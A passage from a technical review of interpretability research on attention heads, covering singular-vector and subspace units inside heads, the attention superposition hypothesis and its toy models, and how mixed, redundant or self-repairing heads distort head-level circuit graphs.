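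However, the terms can be exact without being meaningful. In the four-coordinate example, both jobs have a strength of 1, so SVD may not separate them. It could instead return one term that reads $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and writes $(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and another that reads $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and writes $(0,0,1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. These add up to the same matrix, but each term mixes digits with addresses. SVD would recover the two jobs if their strengths were 2 and 1, but it could not if the features were not perpendicular. The case for these units therefore depends on whether the model's features line up with the singular vectors.

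### Attention scores made from a few directions

The same decomposition applies to the QK circuit. Before the softmax, and leaving out biases, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few of the 64 terms usually account for most of the score. For each score, they discarded the largest set of terms whose total was zero or less. For example, if the terms were 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, this rule would keep only 9 and 5. On 256 IOI prompts, 20 or fewer terms typically remained, and often just two or three. Results were similar on random text.

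For some heads, the number of terms fits what the head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses one term, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six. Head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, uses many. This is expected, because checking whether two tokens are identical requires all the information about them, so no small set of directions is a good unit for that job.

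Franco and Crovella also tested whether the directions matter to the model's answer. They removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the directions a later head was using. This usually changed the residual vector's length by less than 1%, but it made the model worse at IOI for almost every connection they tested. Adding more of that part made the model better. The effect on the answer is causal evidence, whereas the later head's score was almost bound to fall because the directions were chosen for contributing to it.

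The discarding rule is a weaker basis for the claim that attention is sparse, because it would shorten any list with many negative terms. The important comparison is with other directions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, made it in Pythia-160M, using saved copies from throughout its training. For a list of terms $a_1, \dots, a_n$ they calculated

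$$S = \frac{\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k |a_k|\big)^2}{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k a_k^2}$$

which is 1 if all the terms are the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they applied this to the score for one token minus the average score for the others. In the heads of the IOI circuit, $S$ fell during training, meaning that fewer terms came to dominate. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the strengths, the fall disappeared. Some of the largest terms also had small $\sigma_k$, so the sparsity does not come from a few very strong directions.

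These results support singular vectors as a good basis for describing why a head attends to a given token, but they do not establish that each direction does a separate job. For instance, Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* reports that some of the directions act as control signals that make heads attend to the first token, which heads commonly do when they have nothing useful to copy.

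### Why features might line up with singular vectors

To study why training would produce this alignment, Franco and colleagues also built a toy model in which they could observe the features directly. The model had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one attention head had to attend to an earlier token when the current token contained one chosen feature and the earlier token contained another. After training, the head's top pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features, and the other features had become perpendicular to them.

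They then proved a result for this simple case. If the head should respond only to feature $x_1$ in the current token and $y_1$ in the earlier one, training leaves it with a single pair of singular vectors,

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$, the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the current token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for the earlier token. If the features spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact. If not, the singular vectors tilt away from the features. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven the features of GPT-2 are, using SAE features as a stand-in. With nearly that much unevenness in the toy model, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

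Alignment also held for 20 pairs of features at once, but each pair had a different target strength, which avoids the ties that can make SVD mix two jobs. When there were more features than the head had dimensions, some went into superposition inside the head, although most singular vectors still aligned. The toy model has only one head, whereas many heads in a real model read the same residual stream, and features that are perpendicular for one head may not be perpendicular for another.

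The evidence from real models is indirect. If singular vectors align with features, attention scores should be sparse, and Franco and colleagues found sparse scores. However, they did not compare the singular vectors with known features, and they say that some singular vectors might instead follow directions common to many features.

### Directions inside a name mover

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular directions as nodes throughout GPT-2 small, in the QK and OV circuits of heads and in the input and output matrices of MLP blocks. They trained a mask for every direction, much as Haider and colleagues did for neurons.

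| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence from full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The circuits are small, but the low exact-match score on Greater-Than suggests that many answers can change even when the divergence is modest. The search could also have found shortcuts, as with other trained masks. Singular directions are harder to justify for MLP blocks than for heads, because they ignore the separate nonlinearity in each neuron.

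Ahmad and colleagues then described three directions in head 9.6, one of the name movers. The first separates names (average activation +3.52) from words for actions (−4.44). The second is strongest on names, often more so at their first mention. The third is 20 to 25 times as active on the first token of a text as on any other, and it resembles directions in other heads.

They conclude that the head combines several independent computations. But distinguishing names from actions and making names stand out are both useful for moving names, so these two directions could be parts of one job. The third may only help the head attend to the first token when it has nothing to copy. These three functions are less clearly unrelated than copying digits and completing web addresses. A better test would be to remove the directions for one of the jobs of a head like 10.2 and check that the head can still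 do the other.

The causal evidence in *Beyond Components* is also limited. On the pronoun task, changing the activation of certain directions always switched the model's answer between "he" and "she". Those directions favour one pronoun over the other in the output, so a large enough change along them would switch the answer whether or not the model normally relied on them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to causally relevant functions, and that they have not fully separated causes from correlations.

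### Six dimensions for adding a number

A unit inside a head could also be a subspace, meaning a group of directions that work together. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed example in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. They gave Llama-3-8B five pairs of numbers that differed by the same amount $k$, such as 5 → 8 and 12 → 15, and then the first number of a new pair to complete. The model was right 87% of the time.

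To find where the model represented $k$, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts with the same $k$, then added a combination of these averages to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples. A search over all 1,024 heads found 33 that together made the model add $k$. When they replaced the averages for 30 of these heads with averages over every value of $k$, so that only the other three supplied information about $k$, accuracy was still 79%. This suggests that the 30 heads supply only general information, such as that the answer should be a number.

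The three heads also matter when the model sees the examples normally. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%, while ablating three other heads chosen at random usually had almost no effect. Each head might seem to have the same job, but that doesn't settle whether the job needs the whole head.

PCA on each head's averages for the 30 values of $k$ showed that six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six in each head lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. Because 30 averages can vary in at most 29 directions, the reduction to six directions is from 29 at most, not from the head's full 128 dimensions, but it is still large.

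Within the six dimensions, Hu and colleagues found directions whose activations rise and fall as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four with periods up to 10 represent the last digit of $k$, and the other two represent its approximate size. In the head they studied most closely, keeping only the four short-period directions preserved the last digit but often not the whole answer, and removing them made the last digit wrong.

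A single direction would be too small a unit here. A cosine wave with period 10 has the same value for 3 and 7, so the model needs at least one more wave to tell them apart. Removing only the direction with period 2 caused few errors. The right division may also depend on the method and the task. The Lorsa heads that He and colleagues found for ordinary addition implement a collection of unrelated rules of thumb.

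The causal evidence is stronger for Hu and colleagues' subspaces than for the three directions in head 9.6, because interventions on the subspaces changed the predicted part of the answer. But the subspaces come from activations on one family of prompts, whereas singular vectors come from the weights and are the same for every task. PCA finds only what varies with $k$, so it cannot show whether the rest of each head does unrelated work on other text.

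## Whether one function is spread over several heads

Splitting a head into directions helps when one head does several jobs, but when several heads share one job, the directions inside each head would show only a fragment of it. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, language models spread single attention functions over several heads, and each of those heads takes part in several functions.

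Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use "superposition" only for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Superposition in this sense is a stronger claim than that heads share work. If ten heads share three computations, the computations are distributed but not in superposition. Much of the disagreement about the evidence comes from this difference.

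### The skip-trigram model

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* introduced the hypothesis with a toy model. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. In a skip-trigram, written A … B → C, the next token is C if A came earlier and the current token is B.

The researchers chose skip-trigrams of the form "A … B C" that share the same A but have different B and C. One head can't learn several of these without errors, for the same reason that it confuses "keep … in mind" with "keep … at bay": its OV circuit depends on the earlier token, A, but not on the current token, B. When the data contained more of these skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model encoded each one across at least two heads. They called this superposition and warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

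They did not yet understand the algorithm. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how two heads can do the task. Suppose the skip-trigrams are 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, and every next token is equally likely if there is no 0. The first head attends to the current token and raises the logit of the matching answer, whether or not a 0 came earlier. The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, cancelling it.

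| Tokens | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | raises 4 | nothing | raises 4 |
| 0 … 2 | raises 5 | nothing | raises 5 |
| no 0 … 1 | raises 4 | lowers 4 | nothing |
| no 0 … 2 | raises 5 | lowers 5 | nothing |

On its own, the first head would predict 4 after every 1, and the second would never raise the right answer's logit. Their summed outputs give the right answer in all four cases, even though each head's OV circuit processes only one token at a time.

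The same two heads can handle many skip-trigrams, since each new one only adds an entry to what the heads write for the current token. If every skip-trigram counts as a function, there are more functions than heads. But the algorithm is also an if-statement with one part per head. One head makes a prediction, and the other cancels it unless a 0 is present. Anthropic's researchers said they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description.

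However, in the trained models, each head handled only a subset of the skip-trigrams. The two-head algorithm therefore shows that the task can be done without superposition, but not that trained models do it that way.

*Gated Attention Blocks* used the same kind of data to test a way of undoing the sharing. The researchers trained a modified attention block to imitate the original, with gates on the QK circuit and a sparsity penalty. The modified block mapped each representation that the original had spread over several heads to a single head. This is encouraging for the method, but the doubt about whether the toy data involve superposition at all applies here too.

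### Two heads that narrow down an answer

Other researchers followed with a toy task in which the current token is always 0, so the first model's conflict can't arise. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, among irrelevant tokens, and ends with a 0. At that 0, a one-layer model with two heads has to name which of the ten possible unordered pairs appeared.

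In the solution they describe, each head had a strict order of preference and attended only to the signal it ranked highest among those present. The first head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second's was 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4:

1. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if there had been one, so the pair must contain 3 and not 2. It raises {1,3}, {3,3} and {3,4}.
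2. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1 in the same way. It raises {2,4}, {3,4} and {4,4}.
3. Only {3,4} gets a contribution from both heads, so it has the highest total.

This works for all ten pairs. It also shows that a head's output can carry information about tokens it doesn't attend to, because attending to one token implies that no preferred token is present.

It is still doubtful that this is superposition, because one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions. The head attends equally to both signals. Each signal adds 3 to the score of the pair that contains it twice and 2 to the score of every other pair that contains it. For the signals 3 and 4, the pair {3,4} gets 4, {3,3} and {4,4} each get 3, and no other pair gets more than 2. The task is therefore arguably one function, and each of the two heads does about half of it. The researcher who led the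 work later largely accepted this objection.

The model tended to split the work between two heads even when each was large enough to do it alone. So a function spread over two heads does not prove that the model had too few heads.

### Five functions in two heads

A third toy model comes closer to the strict definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), researchers started with five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern $A^f$ and OV circuit $W^f$, and trained a model to imitate all five with two heads. The model learned a matrix $M$ that mixed the five attention patterns into two, and used the same matrix to mix the five OV circuits.

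The cost of this sharing follows from multiplying out the two heads. If $m_f$ is the column of $M$ for feature $f$, their summed output, before a final ReLU, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_f M_{kf} A^f\Big)\Big(\sum_g M_{kg} W^g\Big)x = \sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A^f W^g x$$

where $A^f$ acts on the token positions and $W^g$ on the vector at each position. The terms with $f = g$ are the ones the model wants. The others attend where one feature would and copy what another would. They would vanish if the five columns were perpendicular, but each column has only two entries, so at most two of them can be.

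The errors matter little if the unwanted terms are usually close to zero, as they are when each OV circuit responds to only a small part of what is in the residual stream. This would explain why Anthropic's researchers tended to see superposition only when the OV circuits were sparse. In those cases, the five columns formed a regular geometric arrangement much like that of features in superposition.

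This model does have more functions than heads, but its heads are unrealistic. The model receives five ready-made attention patterns and can subtract one from another. A real head has to produce its pattern with a QK circuit and a softmax, which never gives a negative weight. The model shows that an attention layer could benefit from superposition, but not that training would produce it in a normal transformer.

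### When the right computation is known

Researchers don't know which functions the heads in a language model are supposed to carry out. A head they can't interpret might do several jobs or only part of one, or they might have divided the computation the wrong way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, avoids this problem by using data for which researchers can work out the correct computation in advance.

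*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies transformers trained on factored sequence processes, in which several hidden factors develop independently and together determine each token. To predict the next token, a model has to keep an estimate of every factor and update each one separately. The paper reports that the transformers represent each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, even in models with up to 480 dimensions, far more than the factors needed.

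It would be natural to expect the heads to divide up in the same way, with each one updating a single factor. The ICML study found that they need not. Write $P_f$ for the projection onto the subspace of factor $f$. What position $j$ contributes to that factor at position $i$ is

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, P_f\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

The correct update fixes this sum for every factor, but many different sets of heads can produce it.

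For example, suppose that a certain earlier token should contribute to factor 1 with weight 0.6 and to factor 2 with weight 0.2. Two specialised heads could do this directly. One gives the token 0.6 of its attention and copies only factor 1, and the other gives it 0.2 and copies only factor 2. But two mixed heads could give it 0.5 and 0.3. If the first copies factor 1 with strength 1.5 and factor 2 with strength −0.5, and the second does the reverse, the totals are

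$$1.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6, \qquad -0.5 \times 0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.2$$

The same strengths work for every earlier token if each mixed head's attention pattern is a three-to-one blend of the two specialised patterns. Both layers then compute exactly the same thing, but the weights 0.6 and 0.2 do not appear in the second layer's attention patterns.

In the trained transformers, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to update a single factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data-generating process (roughly, how long the past stays relevant).

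The study introduces "effective subspace attention" to recover the computation when single heads can't be interpreted on their own. This number combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits send to a given subspace. In the example, a measure of this kind would give 0.6 for factor 1 and 0.2 for factor 2 in both layers.

This example is good evidence that perpendicular features don't guarantee separate heads, but it isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. The two mixed heads carry two functions, so a change of basis recovers two specialised heads, just as rotating the axes separates two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). A graph of whole heads would be misleading with or without superposition, but the problem is easier to fix when there are no more functions than heads.

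### Why more heads might help

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to divide attention functions between heads, based on the limits of the QK circuit. When the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are items to represent, the items' vectors overlap, so a head that detects one item also responds slightly to others. If the model has to recognise many relations between items, it can reduce this interference by assigning different relations to different heads. The paper uses this to explain why many small heads often work better than a few large ones, until the heads have too few dimensions to work properly.

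By this argument, a model could benefit from using several heads for what a person might call one function, such as matching a word with related words. But the paper's construction partitions the relations among the heads, so each head could still have a clear job of its own, which is almost the opposite of superposition, where the jobs overlap.

Some functions also need more than one head. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) credits Viswanathan with the observation that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The reason is easy to see if the head attends from a fixed final token. Let $a_j$ be the unnormalised attention weight of bit $j$ and $c_j$ the classifier's score for its value vector, both of which depend only on that bit. The classifier answers yes if the weighted average of the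 scores exceeds a threshold $t$. Multiplying by the total weight, which is positive, turns this into

$$g(x_1, x_2) = a_1(x_1)\big(c_1(x_1) - t\big) + a_2(x_2)\big(c_2(x_2) - t\big) + \text{constant} > 0$$

where the constant comes from the final token. Each bit has its own term, so $g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0)$. XOR would require both terms on the right to be positive and neither term on the left to be, which is impossible.

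Two heads are enough to compute the XOR of two bits. One attends to a 1 if either bit is 1, so its output shows whether at least one bit is 1. The other attends to a 0 if either bit is 0, so its output shows whether both bits are 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives XOR. Neither head computes XOR alone, but each does something easy to describe, so this is ordinary division of labour, which a component graph with the two heads as nodes would represent well.

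### Evidence from real language models

In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported what they called significant evidence of attention superposition in a real model. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. Each feature $f$ reads a direction at earlier positions, moves its activation $a_f$ with a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes along $d_f$:

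$$\text{output}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Those features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

This shows that combinations of heads describe the layer more compactly than single heads do. But suppose two heads both copy the word "board" from earlier text. A transcoder that can combine heads needs one feature for this, while the restricted version needs one for each head, so the number of active features would double even though each head makes sense on its own. The attention to unrelated tokens is harder to explain this way and fits superposition better. Jermyn and colleagues call the comparison a "moderate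 update" towards the hypothesis.

They also found signs of sharing across layers. To reach the same error, one SAE trained on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for the two layers. However, they chose these layers for having the clearest induction heads. If heads in both layers copy the same tokens, a joint feature could replace two separate ones without any superposition.

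Bushnaq and colleagues approached the problem through a model's weights instead of its activations. They studied a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. The subcomponents are trained so that only a few matter on any input, and so that the model still works when the others are ablated in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In an attention layer, the matrices for all the heads are joined, so one subcomponent can span several heads.

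In the second layer, most of the subcomponents spanned several heads. One head was a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, but other heads in the layer also attended to that token. A single query subcomponent appeared to be responsible for this attention in all of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to those tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

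The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as expected by chance or slightly less, so they did not seem to be copies of one another. This weakly suggests that the model uses several heads to move more information from the previous token than one head could carry.

The same query subcomponent also took part in a second behaviour, attending to earlier punctuation and line breaks. This behaviour was spread over most of the heads, which attended at different distances. A third behaviour, which links verbs like "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", was mainly in one head, with a smaller contribution from another. So even within one layer, behaviours vary a good deal in how widely they are spread over heads.

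These are the most detailed natural examples of functions that several heads share, but they don't establish superposition. The subcomponent behind the previous-token behaviour was active on nearly every token, so it may act as a constant signal that any head could use. Ablating it changes all the heads at once, which would reduce their attention to recent tokens whether they worked together or independently. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to have found more computations than heads, and say this might not happen in general.

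### What a confirmed example would need

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic, including several of the researchers behind the earlier work, wrote that they suspected some functions were spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They also doubted whether the existing toy models captured anything that happens in real heads. This doesn't contradict the evidence from the transcoders, which concerns averages over many features. But nobody has yet shown that a particular function is in superposition.

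Finding several heads with the same apparent role does not show that one function is spread over them. The three name movers in the IOI circuit all attend to "Mary" and copy it, but each can be understood without the other two. Together they might strengthen the same contribution, or they might move different information about the name or work best on different sentences. If other heads take over after an ablation, that shows only that the model has more than one way to perform the task. Luger and colleagues likewise exclude a group of heads that together determine where to break a line, because each head is interpretable on its own even though the group's behaviour is complex.

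They describe two kinds of example that would be more convincing. One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The other is a function spread across the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active. Researchers who looked only at each head's strongest examples would miss the second kind.

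Strict superposition also requires the heads to share more functions than there are heads, as in Anthropic's model with five functions and two heads. Having more functions than heads is not enough to show superposition, however, because one head can do several unrelated jobs without it. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head, which does three jobs, is such a case. A convincing study would have to show that several functions depend on overlapping combinations of the same heads, and that changing one combination affects its own function but leaves the others mostly intact.

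The lack of such an example is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers have usually started with heads whose attention patterns they could interpret, and functions in superposition are the ones this approach would be least likely to find.

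## What mixed and shared heads do to a head-level graph

A head-level graph gives each head one node, and most methods give each node one score. If a head does several jobs, its score adds their effects together. If several heads do the same job, each head's score depends on whether the others are still working. So a graph can mislead even when researchers have measured the effect of every head correctly.

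### Three errors with simple numbers

Suppose a head raises the margin of the right answer (its logit minus that of the wrong answer) by 2.0 through one feature and lowers it by 1.6 through another. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 0.4. A head that only adds 0.5 would rank higher. If the circuit includes only heads with an effect of at least 0.5, it leaves out the first head, although removing just the helpful feature would lower the margin by 2.0.

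Attribution scores have the same problem. Li and Subramani, for example, score a head by summing gradient times activation change over all its dimensions, so contributions of −2.0 and +1.6 become −0.4. Summing absolute values wouldn't solve this, because a head's coordinates are arbitrary and the total would depend on the choice of axes. Summing over token positions can also make effects cancel.

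Activation patching avoids the error if the corrupted prompt changes only the helpful feature, since the patch measures that feature's full effect of 2.0. But if the harmful feature is present in only half the prompts and the researcher ablates the whole head, the measured effect is 0.4 on those prompts and 2.0 on the rest. The head then seems to matter only sometimes, even though its helpful feature contributes the same amount every time.

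The second error comes from redundancy. Suppose three heads each send 1.0 to a later component, which responds the same way to any total of 0.5 or more. Ablating one head leaves 2.0 and ablating two leaves 1.0, so the output changes only when all three are ablated. Noising the heads one at a time would therefore miss all three, although denoising would find each of them.

A pruning algorithm like ACDC would remove the first head, then the second, and then have to keep the third. The resulting graph has one head where the model has three, and which one depends on the search order. Averaged gradients do better here. If the later component's output rises one-for-one with its input up to 0.5 and then stays flat, the gradient is 1 for the first sixth of the way from no input to the full 3.0, and 0 after that. Each head therefore gets a score of about 1/6, and the three scores add up to 0.5.

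This error can occur only if a component or the metric stops responding to changes, for example because the component is saturated or the metric counts only right answers. If the three heads add directly to the margin, ablating any one of them lowers the margin by 1.0.

For the third error, suppose that one head helps with two tasks, using feature A for the first and feature B for the second:

| Ablated unit | Margin lost on first task | Margin lost on second task |
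|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Feature A | 1.5 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0 | 1.2 |

A head-level graph contains only the information in the first row, so the tasks appear to share a mechanism. Across a whole circuit, the overlap between heads can be much higher than the overlap between features. Researchers often measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. But if each task uses one feature per head, and the tasks use the same feature in only three of the eight shared heads, the overlap between features is 3/17, or 0.18.

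Splitting heads into the right features would fix the first and third errors, but not the second, because features can be redundant too.

### When other components seem to compensate

Ablation scores can also be too low because of self-repair, in which later components make up for some of the damage. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an early example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that during factual recall, ablating one whole attention layer caused another to compensate, although an ablation typically affected only a few of the later layers. The models did this even when trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off and so might be expected to encourage backups.

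Some self-repair does not require any component to respond. If ablating a head makes the residual vector smaller, layer normalisation scales up everything left in it. For example, if the vector becomes 5% smaller, the other contributions grow by about 5%. If they added up to 6.0, they grow by 0.3, so ablating a head that contributes 1.0 lowers the total by only 0.7.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect in head 11.10 of Pythia-160M. The head is in the last attention layer, in parallel with that layer's MLP block, so no later component can respond to its removal. Any recovery must therefore come from normalisation. The paper measured this recovery on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was greatest, so it is probably less important on ordinary tokens.

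The most recent explanation is that many components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component before it was removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of the true-or-false signal in these core neurons and measured what later units contributed. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement.

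A backup that switches on when the signal fails should contribute a constant amount until some threshold and then change. Instead, the contribution of most units followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The first term does not depend on the core neurons. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly unit $r$ responds to them, and a unit with a negative slope is a counterweight. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin by 2.1 in the normal model, summed over true and false statements, and raised it by as much as 3.9 once the researchers reversed the signal strongly enough.

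Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate ones, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The pattern held on IOI in GPT-2 small for seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach, all of them counterweights. However, the researchers chose units that write words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not apply to components in general. The lines held only over the range of naturally occurring activations.

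An ablation score can therefore understate what a head itself contributes. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin and a later component always cancels half of that. Ablating the head removes both effects, so it lowers the margin by 1.0. The later component's contribution changes from −1.0 to 0, which makes it look as if it is compensating for the missing head. The score of 1.0 is the correct total effect of removing the head, but it is only half of what the head adds.

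Self-repair affects layers, heads and neurons alike, so it isn't a reason to prefer one kind of unit. But smaller units make counterweights easier to find. An MLP block that contains both counterweights and neurons that pass the signal on can have a small total effect because the two partly cancel, like the head with effects of 2.0 and −1.6.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific to their task

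Li and Subramani tested whether component and neuron circuits describe particular tasks. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the nodes that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

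$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they zeroed one task's circuit at a time and tested the model on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they ablated the circuit of task $B$, then

$$\text{specificity gap for } A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the other five tasks' circuits. They also measured necessity, which is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and blocks, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.

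| Circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Components therefore recur across examples of a task, which neurons rarely do, but unlike neurons they are hardly specific to the task. Using average activations instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

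Much of the lack of specificity may come from the MLP blocks. By the paper's counts, the component circuits found with averaged gradients include more than half of the model's MLP blocks for every task. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. A circuit with 10% of Gemma's 234 components has 24 nodes, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks share at least 22, so even circuits for unrelated tasks would overlap heavily. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks is also likely to ruin its performance on everything.

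The results for RelP fit this explanation. Its 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points, compared with −1.0 to 1.1 in the other three models. RelP's circuits for Gemma contain at most about half of the blocks, far fewer than the circuits from averaged gradients. The neuron circuits for Gemma 2 2B are much smaller still, with about 2,200 neurons on average, less than 1% of the total. So part of the difference in specificity between components and neurons could be due to how much of the model each ablation removes.

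The low reuse of neurons also needs some caution, because most of the neurons in each circuit may hardly matter. A circuit with 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B has about 24,000 neurons. If a task depended on the same 200 neurons every time, as many as Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement, those neurons would make up less than 1% of each example's circuit, and reuse could still be very low. Li and Subramani also tried circuits with 1% of the neurons and still found much lower reuse than for components, but even those circuits have over 2,000 neurons in Gemma.

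Two tasks did not fit the general pattern, and only Addition had clearly specific components. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that were in Addition's circuit but not in another task's, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on Addition and 25% on the other tasks. For this test, they counted only components that appeared in the circuit for every example. For the other five tasks, ablating the components that two circuits shared did the most damage, and the components found in only one circuit were not specific to their task.

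IOI was the only task on which ablating the neuron circuit did not change the model's accuracy. This may be because attention heads perform most of the computation for IOI, and ablating a circuit of MLP neurons does not remove any heads.

The scoring method affected the circuits more than the task did. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits found with averaged gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This makes it risky to treat any one of these graphs as *the* circuit for a task, although both methods show the same broad contrast between components and neurons.

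### Dictionary features in the same test

Li and Subramani tested whether dictionary features are a good compromise between components, which may be too coarse, and neurons, which may be too fine. They used SAEs on the residual stream after each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and the feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while for components it was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

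Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features, yet about as necessary. Their smaller size makes them easier to interpret, but they were not much more consistent than the neuron circuits. Larger dictionaries did not help on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

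The IOI results suggest one reason reuse is low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani ablated the top features of each prompt separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units), enough to bring its probability close to zero. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If the features for "Mary" and "Alice" are different, a circuit made only of recurring features has to leave both out, even if the model treats all names the same way.

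### Shared machinery or separate jobs

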